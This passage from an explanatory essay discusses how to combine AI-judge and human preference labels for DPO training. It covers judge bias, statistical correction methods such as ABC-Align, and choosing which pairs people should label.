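One vote from this judge is much more accurate than one person's vote, and about as accurate as five people's votes combined. But the judge's error rate stays at 10% however many times the developer queries it, while combining nine people's votes lowers the rate to 4.9%. At 50 cents each, those nine votes would cost $4.50 per pair, so few developers would collect them for a whole dataset. They rarely need to, because people's random errors also largely cancel out over many pairs in DPO training, while the judge's consistent errors don't.

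Real people aren't this independent, because they share habits and cultural assumptions. Nine annotators may all miss the same detail if the instructions don't mention it. Still, their shared mistakes often differ from a VLM's. For example, everyone who checked VLFeedback's clock picture saw the clock that GPT-4V missed.

### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Adding some human labels to a large AI-labelled dataset doesn't remove this kind of error. Banerjee and colleagues found that mixed data generally did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, below both human data alone (59%) and synthetic data alone (72%). Price is part of the difficulty, because at the study's prices, a developer who spends 90% of the budget on human labels still gets about 14 synthetic examples for every human one.

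Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels differently, to measure how wrong the AI labels are. The AI judge labels a large set of $N$ pairs and also a small set of $n$ pairs that people have labelled. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{AI}}_{N} - \big(\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{AI}}_{n} - \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{human}}_{n}\big)$$

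The term in brackets is the effect of using the judge's labels instead of people's on the same pairs. Subtracting it removes the judge's average bias. If a different model wrote the answers in the human-labeled set, the method also reweights those pairs to resemble the large set.

The same calculation works for a simple percentage. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the judge picks the longer answer 62% of the time and people pick it 50% of the time. The judge's bias is 12 points, and subtracting that from 60% gives a corrected figure of 48%.

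The size of the human-labelled set limits the precision of this estimate. If the judge and the people disagree on 20% of the 500 pairs, the standard error is about 2.0 points with 10,000 AI labels and 1.9 with a million. Increasing the human-labelled set to 2,000 pairs would reduce it to 1.1. The 500 human labels alone would give 2.2, so the 10,000 AI labels add little in this example. They help more when the judge agrees with people more often.

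Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove a general version of this limit. Any correction of this type that removes the bias completely has an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, except in a special case where the human and AI signals are perfectly correlated. More AI labels can't lower it further. Their method therefore keeps some of the bias when that reduces the total error. With an unlimited supply of AI labels, the best weight for the human correction is

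$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the judge's bias and $S$ is the variation in the human signal that the judge's labels can't predict. Take $B^2 = 0.01$ and $S = 1$. With 100 human labels, the best weight is 0.5, and the expected squared error is half that of a full correction. With 1,000 human labels, the weight is 0.91 and the advantage nearly disappears. So a developer with very few human labels should correct the judge only partly, because the correction itself is unreliable.

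The experiments are less convincing than the theory. Xia and colleagues made their "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the original labels at random, then restored a fifth of the dataset to the original labels. In a task of writing positive film reviews, ordinary DPO on the mixture won 83.9% of comparisons with the starting model. The corrected version won 93.3%, and DPO on all the original labels won 96.1%. This is a large improvement, but random flips are an easy kind of error to correct, and the "human" labels in that task came from GPT-4o mini.

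Lee and colleagues' method, SSPO, uses a few labelled pairs to find a score threshold that separates good answers from bad ones, then applies it to many unlabelled answers. They report better results with 1% of the UltraFeedback dataset than strong competing methods achieved with 10%. Liu and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback's preferences are AI-generated, so this result shows how to use fewer labels but doesn't test human ones. Frankel and colleagues' largest DPO experiment also uses UltraFeedback. All three methods were tested on text, and none has yet been used to correct a judge that can't see part of an image.

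### Choosing which pairs people should label

If people can label only a small part of the data, it makes sense to choose the most informative comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison is most informative when its outcome is uncertain. Liu and colleagues give its information as proportional to $p(1-p)$ times a term for how much the two answers differ, where $p$ is the probability that one answer wins. For equally different answers, a pair with even odds gives about five times as much information as one where an answer has a 95% chance of winning.

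AI ratings can help find the uncertain pairs. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that people agreed with each other more on prompts where AI ratings clearly separated the two responses, in both text and audio. It suggests using fewer annotators for those prompts and more for the ambiguous ones. That should save money, but fewer people would check the pairs on which the AI judge is confidently wrong, such as when GPT-4V confidently misses a clock on the wall.

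A developer therefore also needs some human labels on randomly chosen pairs. These labels can be fairly unreliable and still expose a systematic fault. In the earlier example, people err on 25% of pairs and the judge always fails on small objects. Labeling a random sample of 500 pairs once each, at 50 cents a label, would cost $250. About 50 of the pairs would involve small objects, and people would contradict the judge on roughly 37 of those, or 75%. On the other 450 pairs, they would contradict it only 25% of the time. The difference is obvious once the developer sorts the results by type of question, but the developer has to think of doing that.

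People can supply exact answers as well as comparisons. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed budget between exact answers and human judgements of which of two AI outputs is closer to the truth, and finds that a mixture is best. For pictures of crowds, for example, a developer might pay for exact counts on some images and, on the rest, for cheaper judgements of which of two estimates is closer.

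Human effort may be most useful for guiding automatic labelling. The Skywork team verified fewer than 500,000 pairs by hand and used them to direct the automatic selection of tens of millions more. They credit the hand-verified pairs, about 2% of the final data, with most of the improvement in their reward models. Adding 12 million pairs without this selection barely changed performance.
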